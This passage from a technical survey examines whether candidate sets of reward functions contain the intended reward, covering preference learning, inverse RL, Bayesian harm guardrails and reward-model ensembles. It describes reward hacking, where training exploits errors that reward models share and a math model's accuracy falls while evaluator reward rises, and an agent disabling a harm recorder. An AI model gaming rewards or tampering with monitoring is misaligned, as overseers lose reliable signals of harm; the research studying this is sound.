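Keeping R₀ doesn't ensure that the agent performs well. Zhan and colleagues compare FREEHAND's policy with any target policy, such as the best one. They assume realizability, bounded rewards and i.i.d. pairs of runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost relative to the target is at most

constant × (concentrability coefficient) × κ × √(ln(K/δ) ÷ N),

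where N is the number of comparisons and the bracketing number again replaces K for infinite classes.

The factor κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of Φ over the possible reward gaps. It is large when people almost always pick the better run, because their answers then give little information about how much better it is. With the logistic function and gaps of up to 10, κ is about 22,000, so the bound is of little numerical use unless N is very large.

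The concentrability coefficient measures missing overlap. For a reward function R, it divides one error by another:

(R's error about the target policy's advantage over the reference) ÷ (R's root-mean-square error about reward gaps between pairs in the data).

The coefficient is the largest such ratio over the whole class, or zero if none is positive. If it rises from 1 to 10, the same accuracy takes 100 times as many comparisons. In the coin game, the two reward functions agree on the ordinary runs but differ on runs with a moved coin, so the ratio's denominator is zero and the coefficient is infinite. The performance bound then gives no guarantee, even though R₀ is still in the set and the worst-case value remains a valid lower bound on the policy's advantage over the reference.

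The coefficient can be finite even when likelihood-ratio weights are not. Suppose that every hypothesis in the class awards a points for the coin and b points for the right end, with a and b unknown. Comparisons in which runs achieve one goal without the other can determine a and b up to a common scale, and Φ fixes that scale in the choice model. The agent can then score a level whose layout never appeared in the data. This works because of the form shared by all hypotheses in the class, so the result depends on the assumption that R₀ also has this form.

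When the class contains every possible function of a run, the coefficient can be as large as the square root of the largest ratio of a run's probability under the target policy to its probability in the data. For long runs this ratio can be huge, even if each step is common in the data. Zhan and colleagues prove that overlap at each step isn't enough. In some problems, every method loses a fixed amount of value on average, however many comparisons people make. This happens because people judge whole runs, so their answers don't show which step was good.

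The basic algorithm assumes that the agent knows how the environment responds to its actions. A second version drops this assumption by also keeping a confidence set of environment models and taking the worst case over both reward functions and environment models. It still requires the environment's true behaviour, like the true reward function, to belong to a hypothesis class.

The planning step is hard to compute in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest an approximation that turns the constraint on the set into a penalty. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also analyses a method that differs from the one used in practice. The analysed method builds a confidence set of reward functions from comparisons, but the practical algorithm trains a small collection of reward functions and averages them. This collection is not guaranteed to contain R₀.

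### Demonstrations and feasible reward sets

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Many reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere, fit the same behaviour, so researchers have turned to estimating the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that makes the expert's policy optimal. If the expert is optimal for R₀, R₀ is in this set by definition.

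Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define what it means to learn the set in the PAC sense. With probability at least 1 − δ, two things must hold:

- Every reward function in the true set is within ε of one in the estimated set.
- Every reward function in the estimated set is within ε of one in the true set.

The distance between two reward functions is their largest difference over all states, actions and steps. This requirement ensures that the estimated set contains a reward function within ε of R₀, though not necessarily R₀ itself. Over H steps, any policy's total rewards under these two functions differ by at most Hε. The policy's worst-case value over the estimated set, minus Hε, is therefore a valid lower bound on its value under R₀.

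Because the distance looks at the worst state instead of an average one, the bound holds even in states the expert seldom visits. To achieve this, Metelli and colleagues let the learner sample any action in any state at will. The required number of samples grows in proportion to

(H³SA ÷ ε²) × (ln(1/δ) + S),

up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. They also prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. For 100 states, four actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, their lower bound is about 1.5 million samples, even if the learner already knows the expert's policy. It needs the samples to learn how the environment works, because whether an action is optimal depends on where it leads.

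Simplifying the reward functions can make the estimated set less stable. Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and the expert's action leads to a good state slightly more often than the alternative. If sampling error reverses this difference, the expert's choice appears to favour the bad state. Metelli and colleagues show that the true and estimated sets can then be far apart, however small the sampling error.

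Designers often have only a fixed dataset, with no way to sample the states it lacks. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove that without full overlap, even unlimited data can't determine the feasible set. They instead estimate two sets that the data can determine:

- The smaller set contains rewards that make the expert optimal under every environment model consistent with the data.
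- The larger set contains rewards that make the expert optimal under at least one such model.

The larger set is the better choice for coverage because it contains every feasible reward function. The algorithm PIRLO adds a margin for sampling error, so its estimate of the larger set contains the whole true set with high probability. Missing overlap then enlarges the set rather than excluding R₀ from it.

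Large state spaces create a different difficulty, because learning the feasible set can take at least as many observations of the expert as there are states, even when rewards have a simple linear form. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives an example where the expert makes one choice between two actions. In every state, the first action earns an unknown reward θ and the second earns 0. If the expert always picks the first action, θ can be any number from 0 to 1. If the expert picks the second action in even one state and the first in the rest, both actions must be equally good, so θ must be 0. A learner that has seen only the first action can't tell which case is true until it has checked every state.

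Despite this result, a learner that misses the exceptional state would still have coverage, because it would keep every θ from 0 to 1, including the correct value. Its set is too large, but the worst-case rule can still use it safely.

### What the expert model assumes

Lazzati and colleagues stress that even a learner that knows an expert's policy perfectly will infer different reward functions under different assumptions about how the expert chooses actions. The learner might assume that the expert always acts optimally, or that the expert chooses better actions with higher probability but sometimes chooses worse ones.

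One of their examples has an expert who chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. Consider two reward functions:

| Reward function | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Value the expert gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly indifferent between muffin and cake | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Strongly prefers cake | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the learner assumes the expert is optimal, it rejects both functions, since the cake scores higher under each. But if the expert values the cake slightly more and chose the muffin carelessly, the learner has rejected R₀, and more demonstrations of the same choice won't restore it to the set.

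A safer assumption is that the expert gives up at most U in value. With U = 0.01, the learner keeps the nearly indifferent function and rejects the other. Raising U allows for less competent experts but keeps more reward functions, and we can't tell from the demonstrations alone how large U should be. Lazzati and colleagues propose scoring each reward function by how much value the expert would give up under it, which avoids computing the infinite feasible set. Somebody still has to choose a cut-off to turn these scores into a candidate set.

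### Data that are not i.i.d.

An agent that learns while it acts influences its own data, so the data are not i.i.d. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a coverage guarantee for such data. The guarantee is for theories, which are broader than reward hypotheses. Each theory assigns a probability to the next observation, given all earlier ones. To cover R₀, designers could pair each reward hypothesis with a model of the environment and of how people judge outcomes.

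The agent starts with a prior weight for each theory, and the weights add up to 1. After every observation, it updates them by Bayes' rule, which raises the weights of theories that predicted the observation well. The updated weights are called the posterior. The true theory can lose weight through bad luck, but the following calculation bounds how much.

1. Let w be the true theory's current weight and p(z) the probability it gives to observation z. Let m(z) be the average probability of z over all theories, weighted by their current weights.
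2. If z occurs, Bayes' rule changes the true theory's weight to w × p(z)/m(z). The inverse of the weight therefore changes from 1/w to (1/w) × m(z)/p(z).
3. Since the true theory generates the data, z occurs with probability p(z). The expected new inverse is the sum of p(z) × (1/w) × m(z)/p(z) over all z that can occur. The p(z) cancels, which leaves 1/w times the sum of m(z).
4. The values m(z) are probabilities, so their sum is at most 1, and the expected new inverse is at most 1/w.

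A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. The calculation does not require observations to resemble one another, and p(z) can depend on the whole history, including the agent's actions.

Under Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare the supermartingale to a share price that isn't expected to rise. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could expect to profit by buying the share and waiting to sell at that price. Applied to the inverse of the true theory's weight, the inequality means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight never falls below δ times the theory's prior.

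The agent then forms a plausible set. It ranks the theories by weight, and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The combined weight is at most 1, so every theory with a weight of at least α stays in the set. If

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory),

the true theory is in the plausible set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest probability of harm across the set is then an upper bound on the true probability, for every action the agent might consider.

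The result builds on earlier theorems. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses the same inverse-weight argument and shows that it holds whatever policy the agent follows. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduces the α rule for an agent that imitates a person and whose hypotheses describe that person's policy instead of the world.

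### How large the plausible set can be

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely theories and the designers accept δ = 0.05. Each theory has a prior weight of 0.001, so α must be below 0.00005. Every theory starts with 20 times the weight required to stay in the set, so the set initially excludes nothing.

Bengio and colleagues also bound the set's size. If it contains n theories and the top one has weight w₁, their combined weight is at least w₁ ÷ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. This can't exceed 1, so n can't exceed 1 + ln(1/w₁)/(−ln(1 − α)). With α just below 0.00005, the bound gives:

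| Weight of the top theory | Approximate maximum size of the set |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 138,000 |
| 50% | 13,900 |
| 95% | 1,030 |
| 99% | 200 |

Because there are only 1,000 theories, the bound doesn't rule out any of them until the top theory has more than about 95% of the weight. All 1,000 can actually stay in the set when the top theory has 95%. If the other 999 share the rest equally, each has just over 0.00005, which is enough to stay in.

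The rule removes a theory if its likelihood is less than 1/20,000 of the best theory's. A theory that makes each observation half as likely as the best theory does will leave the set after 15 observations. With equal priors, this cut-off is the same as the slack of 9.9 for comparisons, since e⁹·⁹ is about 20,000. The theories that remain for long make predictions close to the truth on the data so far, but they may still predict very different consequences for an action the agent has never tried.

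The theorem also allows infinitely many theories, as long as one can list them and give the true one a positive prior. Cohen and colleagues suggest weighting programs by length, so that each additional bit halves the prior. A true theory that takes 100 bits would then have a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be even smaller. The designers don't know the true theory, so they have to guess its prior. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below that guess.

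Better mathematics can't remove this drawback in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with a true theory and one rival, where the rival predicts a particular first observation with certainty and the true theory gives it probability δ. If that observation occurs, which happens with probability δ, the true theory's weight drops to about δ times its prior, provided the prior was small. The two theories make identical predictions afterwards, so no later evidence restores the lost weight.

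If the data is i.i.d. and the theories all make different predictions, the posterior eventually concentrates on the true theory. The agent could then use a single cautious theory, the one with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. However, the result doesn't establish how much data is enough, and an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns doesn't produce i.i.d. data.

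### Why unprecedented actions look dangerous

Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that keeps a large set of surviving world models. It adds models in order of rank until the set holds more than a share β of the posterior, then applies the worst-case rule to the set. The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person.

For any event that has never happened, such as a fire in the laboratory, a modified world model can agree with the true one until the event first happens and predict zero reward from then on. As long as there has been no fire, both models have predicted every observation equally well, so the ratio of their weights hasn't changed. If the agent keeps the modified model, any plan that starts a fire has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

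The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) ÷ (prior weight of the modified model).

If the modified model has a prior of 0.0001, β must be at least 0.999995 to limit this probability to 5%. The designers don't have to describe the event or know it is dangerous, but the class must include the modified model. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including all world models within certain limits on computing time and memory.

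The argument applies to good events as well as bad ones. A modified model in which the first cure for a disease leads to zero reward also fits all the data. The agent's protection against unforeseen disasters therefore comes with a reluctance to do anything new, unless the mentor does it first.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the plausible set in a small simulation of a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice among options, called arms, that give random rewards. The simulation had ten arms, each with ten features that were randomly present or absent. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list. All 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists were equally likely at the start. Rewards varied around the average with a standard deviation of 1.

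If a reward exceeded a threshold, set at about the average reward one would expect from the best arm, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. High rewards were therefore both desirable and dangerous. An episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the agent tended to choose arms from which it expected high rewards. Before each step, a guardrail blocked every arm whose estimated probability of explosion exceeded a limit. If it blocked all ten arms, the episode ended.

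The experiment compared four ways to estimate this probability, with 10,000 episodes for each setting:

| Estimate of the probability of explosion | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability under the true list, which a real agent wouldn't know | Almost no deaths with a strict limit, but many with a limit of 10% |
| Average over the posterior | No deaths with a strict limit, but frequent deaths with looser ones |
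| Highest in the plausible set | Few deaths and little reward with α near 0, but frequent deaths with α near 1 |
| Single cautious theory from the i.i.d. result | About as cautious as the plausible set with a low α |

Even agents with perfect knowledge died when the risk limit was loose. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death at each of 25 steps has about a 93% chance of dying.

With the plausible set, the guardrail blocked almost every action when α was near 0. Raising α let the agent collect more reward, until early deaths began to reduce the total. At intermediate values, the plausible set performed much like the posterior average, sometimes worse on both reward and deaths and sometimes better on both. The experiment therefore doesn't show a clear practical advantage for the worst case over the average.

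The theorem covers only the cautious end of this range, where α is small. For δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Above 1/1,024, or about 0.001, the guaranteed coverage is zero. In a separate test without guardrails, when α was large, the highest estimate in the plausible set was at least the true probability of explosion far more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for actions with a true 50% chance of explosion, that estimate was usually too low. Less dangerous actions raised the overall rate, so it overstated the protection against more dangerous ones.

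The simulation also ensured realizability by drawing the hidden list from the agent's own hypothesis class. It gave the agent the definition of harm, so the agent only had to learn which arms would cause it.

### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

When people or sensors report harm, the agent observes the report instead of the harm itself. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in their definition of harm. Under "harm occurred", the harm variable is 1 when something harmful happens, and under "harm was recorded", it is 1 when the recording system registers harm.

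While the recording system works, the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" predict the same observations. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their weights by the same factor after each observation, and the ratio between them stays at its prior value however many correct records accumulate. They differ on an action that causes harm and disables the recorder, which is harmful under the first theory but safe under the second.

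The probability that both theories stay in the plausible set until the recorder first fails approaches 1 as α approaches 0. While both are in the set, the worst-case rule treats the action as harmful. If "harm occurred" also counts tampering with the recorder as harm, the agent has a reason to avoid a first act of tampering, even though no past record shows that tampering is bad.

Once the recorder fails, the observations match "harm was recorded", so "harm occurred" tends to lose weight. Suppose "harm occurred" gives each false record a probability of 1 in 1,000, while "harm was recorded" predicts it with near certainty. Two false records then reduce the weight of "harm occurred" relative to "harm was recorded" by a factor of about a million. In the example with 1,000 equally likely theories, this removes "harm occurred" from the plausible set.

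The theorem doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee applies to the theory that generates the observations, and "harm occurred" no longer generates them after the failure. An agent can avoid causing the failure by never tampering, but a broken camera or a careless rater would change the weights in the same way.

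## Do the candidate sets used in practice contain the intended reward?

A confidence set of reward functions keeps its guarantee in new situations only if the hypothesis class contains the intended reward. Otherwise, more data can shrink the set around a wrong hypothesis that fits the data perfectly.

### A set that shrinks around the wrong hypothesis

Suppose the intended reward in the coin game is 2 for getting the coin and 0 otherwise. The designers' class has five hypotheses, one for each value of b: 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each hypothesis gives a reward of b for reaching the right end, whether or not the agent gets the coin.

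People compare pairs of runs on ordinary levels. In each pair, one run reaches the right end and so gets the coin, while the other falls short. Under the logistic choice model, people prefer the successful run 88.1% of the time. With δ = 0.05, the slack for five hypotheses is ln(5/0.05), or about 4.6.

| Hypothesis | Predicted preference for the successful run | Average log-likelihood lost per comparison, relative to b = 2 | Comparisons before it typically leaves the set |
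|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 50.0% | 0.328 | 14 |
| b = 1 | 73.1% | 0.067 | 69 |
| b = 2 | 88.1% | 0 | never |
| b = 3 | 95.3% | 0.041 | 113 |
| b = 4 | 98.2% | 0.130 | 36 |

After a few hundred comparisons, the set usually contains only b = 2. Its actual coverage is zero, despite the stated 95%. More comparisons of this kind can't reveal the error, because b = 2 predicts them exactly as well as the intended reward does.

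Slightly richer data might not expose it either. Suppose that in 5% of comparisons the coin has moved and neither run gets it, though one still reaches the right end. People choose at random in those comparisons, so their overall preference for the run that reaches the end drops to 86.2%. Of the hypotheses in the class, b = 2 still fits best, and a finer class that included b = 1.83 would match even the new overall rate. Someone who looked at the moved-coin comparisons separately would see a 50% preference where b = 2 predicts 88%, but they would have to think of sorting the levels by the coin's position, which no hypothesis in the class uses.

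Bayesian methods behave similarly. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is outside the class and the data are i.i.d., the posterior settles on the theories with the smallest relative entropy to the true one. Relative entropy is the average log-likelihood lost per observation, as in the table. A theory can be closest by this measure and still be badly wrong about situations missing from the data.

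### When a new world model replaces the old features

Designers can easily leave out something like the coin, because they write hypotheses in terms of the features that the agent's world model has at the time. Suppose a warehouse robot describes each situation by three yes-or-no features: whether the package is on the right shelf, whether the aisle is clear and whether the battery is charged. This gives eight descriptions. If a reward function labels each description good or bad, there are 2⁸ = 256 reward functions, and the candidate set can include them all. The set then seems complete, because the robot can't express any other reward function.

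The robot moves to a hospital and learns a better world model with two more features: whether a patient is nearby and whether the package is sterile. There are now 32 descriptions and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, reward functions. None of the original 256 depends on either new feature, so if the intended reward does, it was not among them.

The designers could expand the class to all 4.3 billion functions, but their old judgements would narrow it very little. Suppose those judgements covered all eight of the old descriptions, always with no patient nearby and a non-sterile package. They would fix eight of the 32 labels and leave 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) reward functions in the candidate set. Any situation with a patient nearby is bad under some of these functions, so the worst-case rule can't distinguish between two plans that stay entirely within such situations.

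A new world model may also have nothing that corresponds to an old feature. Someone then has to decide what the old hypotheses should now mean, because they can't be translated mechanically.

### Errors in the model of human behaviour

A learner can infer the wrong set of reward functions even if it starts from a class that contains all of them, because it also needs a behavioural model, which predicts what a person with a given reward function would do, and that model may be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analyse a learner that assumes the model f when the person actually follows g. If the person's true reward function is R₀, the learner sees the policy g(R₀) and infers some reward function R for which f(R) = g(R₀).

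A STARC distance measures how far R can be from R₀. It is 0 when the two reward functions rank policies the same way, about 0.5 when they are unrelated, and 1 when they rank policies in opposite order. The analysis assumes that R₀ is in the class, so any failure comes from the behavioural model.

A learner that uses the common Boltzmann model assumes that people choose better actions with higher probability. When that model is wrong, the inferred reward R always stays within ε of the person's own reward R₀ if and only if the person always behaves as the model predicts for some reward function within ε of R₀. This condition is strict because behaviour close to the model's prediction doesn't ensure that R is close to R₀.

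| Error in the behavioural model | How far the inferred reward can be from R₀ |
|---|---|
| Wrong temperature (how random people's choices are) | 0, so the ranking of policies is still correct |
| Slightly wrong policy | Almost 1, a nearly complete reversal |
| Slightly wrong discount rate | About 0.5 or more |
| Slightly wrong model of how the environment responds | About 0.5 or more |

When a person chooses between two options, a small change in behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. If one option is better by 0.01, the logistic model predicts that the person chooses it 50.25% of the time. If it is worse by 0.01, the prediction is 49.75%, only half a percentage point lower. The reversal can matter because an almost even split can hide a strong preference if the person's choices are much noisier than the model assumes.

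The discount result comes from the bonuses for entering and leaving states, which preserve the best policies only if they are adjusted using the person's discount factor. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the person's is 0.98. A bonus of 1,000 then leaves a remainder of (0.99 − 0.98) × 1,000 = 10 each time the person enters the state. If other rewards are around 1, this remainder dominates the person's behaviour, yet the learner treats the reward functions with and without the bonus as equivalent.

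These are worst-case results. A single bad pair of reward functions is enough for a model to fail the test, so typical errors may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate suggest that a restricted class could exclude the bad pairs, but designers would then have to make sure the class still contained R₀.

Better behavioural models also reduced the error in the inferred reward in experiments by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate (2024) cite in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But Skalse and Abate don't expect any model to be completely accurate. Most models are based on the assumptions that people discount exponentially and are neutral about risk, and psychologists have found that people often depart from both.

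Learning the behavioural model and the reward from the same behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations can't rule out degenerate answers. For example, a perfectly rational person with reward R acts the same way as a perfectly anti-rational person with reward −R.

### Hypotheses that describe the world only in part

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced in 2020, weakens the realizability assumption. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for every possible observation, but the real world is too complicated for an agent inside it to hold a complete hypothesis that is exactly true. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be a set of probability distributions, which describes the world only partially.

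In the coin game, a partial hypothesis might specify how far the character can jump but not how the monsters move. The hypothesis is then the set of all distributions consistent with that jump distance. The agent scores a policy by its lowest expected reward across the set, so the score is a lower bound on expected reward however the monsters move. Under suitable conditions on the class of hypotheses, if the real environment belongs to one of the sets, the agent eventually does about as well as it could have guaranteed if it had known that set in advance. The class therefore needs to include a true partial description of the environment, which is much easier to supply than a complete one.

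The basic theory assumes the reward is a known function of the agent's actions and observations, so its partial descriptions are of the environment. We could extend it by making each hypothesis a set of reward functions. For instance, the set of all functions that give 10 for reaching a coin at the right end contains the intended reward. But this set allows any score for any run on a level where the coin has moved, so the worst-case rule gives no basis for choosing.

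A stronger partial hypothesis is more useful. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the agent gets the coin and whether it reaches the right end, is never negative, and never falls when the agent achieves more. If we ignore the cost of a detour, doing both is worth 10 under every such reward, while doing only one might be worth nothing. An agent following the worst-case rule therefore gets the coin and then runs to the end, without the designers having to list the two goals as separate hypotheses.

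However, the designers had to name the coin and the right end as the only things that matter. If they also wanted the character to spare the monsters, the intended reward would again be outside the set. An agent can learn that a partial description of the environment is false by watching what happens, but it has no comparable way to check a partial description of the reward when nobody scores its runs on the new levels.

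### A diverse set can lack a correct candidate

Researchers can train models to generate candidates instead of writing down a class. To find out whether the intended function is among them, they need to check whether any single candidate is right across shifted cases with known answers.

Disagreement between candidates doesn't show that the set contains the intended reward. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the extreme example of a classifier and its exact opposite, which disagree on every case even though they rely on the same features. On yes-or-no questions, one of the two is always right, so together they cover every judgement. But each might be right only half the time, in which case neither is the intended function.

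The original CoinRun experiments contain an accidental example of diversity without coverage. Langosco and colleagues trained each agent with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. They then let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but all 114 times the character reached the wall, the actor kept it running through. The actor seemed to have learned "move right" and the critic "reach the wall". Neither had learned "reach the coin", and across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates.

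In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they offered it a yellow gem and a red line instead, it usually went for the gem (89% of 102 trials). A candidate set for this task would need both "yellow" and "line", but ordinary training produced an agent that mostly followed colour. (Whether the training settles which one is right is a separate question.)

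### Training candidates to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn's method, DivDis, aims to produce candidates that rely on different features:

1. Train a network with several output heads, each of which must classify the labelled training data accurately.
2. At the same time, push the heads' predictions towards statistical independence on unlabelled data from the new setting.
3. Have a person label a few of the new cases on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most right.

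One test used photographs of birds. In the training data, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so a classifier could rely on the background alone. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, with two heads or models for each method.

| Method | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, with labels used to choose the better model | 36.0% |
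| An earlier method for training diverse models | 33.4% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The second row bears on coverage because labels could help only if one of the models already classified by bird. The gain was about one point, so training the same network twice had not produced the intended classifier. One of the DivDis heads came much closer, but it still misclassified more than one in six cases in the worst group. On a dataset of celebrity faces, DivDis reached only 55.0%.

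Lee and colleagues could check coverage more directly on a toy problem with points in a plane. They trained 20 heads, each drawing a straight boundary between two classes, and together the heads spanned the boundaries that fit the data. No comparable check is available when the set of functions that fit the data is too large to inspect.

DivDis also needs unlabelled data in which the features predict different labels, such as photographs of waterbirds over land. The designers don't have to know which features matter, but they need examples of the new setting before the agent acts in it. A similar method in *Agree to Disagree* (2022) loosens this requirement somewhat. It improved performance on a task with cars and trucks even when the unlabelled images contained neither.

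Generating more candidates does not reliably bring the intended reward into the set. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) studies methods that look for several diverse hypotheses so that one of them generalises well. In its experiments, using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and which algorithm was best depended on the unlabelled data. Increasing the number of diverse hypotheses did not fix these problems.

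Newer methods can generate varied models with little compute. *DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) modifies a trained image classifier without retraining it, and searches for versions that match its accuracy but make different predictions. Equal accuracy on familiar data and disagreement elsewhere are evidence of diversity, but a set could have both properties without containing any model that is right on shifted cases.

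All these experiments used classifiers. The most direct evidence for reward functions comes from Aligned AI's work on CoinRun. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore without reward in 50 levels where the coin had been moved, and recorded images from the first 50 time steps of each. Their algorithm, ACE, compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two reward hypotheses, one corresponding to the right end of the level and the other to the coin.

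The "prudent" agent, which used both hypotheses, got the coin in 65.4% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. After a person picked the coin hypothesis, another agent trained on it for 100,000 steps. That agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels and turned back for coins that the standard agent ignored.

In this case, a generated set contained the intended reward, at least approximately, even though the training rewards couldn't distinguish it from a rival. But Armstrong and colleagues measured how often the agents got the coin, not how accurately the coin hypothesis scored new situations. The best agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. The researchers didn't compare it with an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so we can't tell how many misses came from a flawed reward and how many from poor play. The test also covered only one game and one kind of shift.

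Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, apply this approach to cases where a misleading feature is perfectly correlated with the right one. They argue that the training data then cannot determine which generalisation is correct, and propose learning a set of concepts instead of one.

### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Developers of language models often train several reward models on the same human preferences and combine their scores. Such an ensemble resembles a candidate set, but its members usually differ only by chance.

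Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much reward models vary by chance. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising online posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are faithful to a news article.

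The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data but diverged when used to pick the best of many new responses. On the summary and assistant tasks, two models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses first out of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often and tended to score each other's top-ranked responses too highly.

Ensembles of reward models selected better summaries than single reward models did. For the largest reward models, choosing the best of 64 summaries beat the original language model's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with five from different pretraining runs. These win rates were measured with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, which may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues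 used a different language model as the judge, they found more cases in which further training made responses worse.

They also found five ways in which training exploited errors that the reward models shared. For example, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses in the preference data. After training against the ensemble, or against any one of three of its five members, about half of the responses were lists. Summaries of posts doubled in length, and summaries trained for faithfulness became short and left out numbers. These responses were far from the training data, where every member extrapolated in much the same wrong way.

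Taking the minimum score across the ensemble, which applies the worst-case rule to one response at a time, generally worked less well than taking the mean or median. The minimum can't correct an error that all the members share. If every reward model scores a response 5 points too high, the minimum is also 5 points too high.

Many ensembles have even less variety. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models built on a single frozen language model, each with only 2,048 trainable parameters. Training them takes little compute, but all ten depend on the same internal features. If those features don't capture something the designers care about, none of the ten can represent the intended reward.

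Statistics computed from the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the reward models share. Suppose every model gives a response a score of 8. The response may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3, with every model overrating it by 5. The scores are the same in both cases, and the disagreement between models is zero. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in general in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Identifying a shared error requires outside evidence of quality or additional assumptions.

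They also quantify the limited benefit of adding members. If J reward models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. With ρ = 0.5, ten models are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under 2. Higher correlation also reduces the expected disagreement, so an ensemble can look more certain because its members make the same mistakes.

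As an ensemble grows very large, it behaves like the shrinking confidence set in the coin game. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors average out to zero, training against the ensemble approaches the best achievable result as members are added. If the members share a bias, training converges just as reliably, but to the policy that is best for the biased reward.

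Combining models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared models from 20 providers and found little diversity. Its measure of diversity helped predict which pairs would choose the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, though the association was modest. The study compared general language models, not reward models, but developers often use such models as judges.

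Training against several evaluators at once has also failed in practice. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems using only other models' judgements as its reward. Its accuracy improved at first, but then fell with further training while the ensemble's reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator. The researchers could see the decline because they had the correct answers.

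## Can familiar cases settle what is wanted in unfamiliar ones?

Suppose the designers avoid all of these failures, so that their hypothesis class contains the intended reward, nobody misjudges a case, and data are unlimited. The data may still not determine the correct score of a new situation, because reward functions that agree on every case the data could contain can score that situation differently.

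### Two worlds with the same data

Let R₁ and R₂ be reward hypotheses that give the same score to every situation that could appear in the data, but different scores to a new situation x. Either R₁ or R₂ could be the one the designers want. A method turns the data into a set A(x) of possible scores for x. The designers would like A(x) to contain the correct score with probability at least 1 − δ in either case.

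1. In the first world, A(x) must contain R₁(x) with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. In the second world, A(x) must contain R₂(x) with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. The data have the same distribution in both worlds. A(x) depends only on the data, so it has the same distribution too, and both statements hold in each world.
4. By the union bound, A(x) contains both scores with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

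For δ = 0.05, the method must include both answers at least 90% of the time. The argument doesn't depend on the amount of data, so collecting more doesn't help. The same argument shows that a confidence set must contain both R₁ and R₂ with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

A method that gives a single answer does worse. Its probabilities of answering R₁(x) and R₂(x) add up to at most 1, so in one of the two worlds it is right at most half the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) similarly proves that if two models of people's preferences predict identical comparison data, any test for telling them apart has an error rate of at least one half under one of them, at every sample size.

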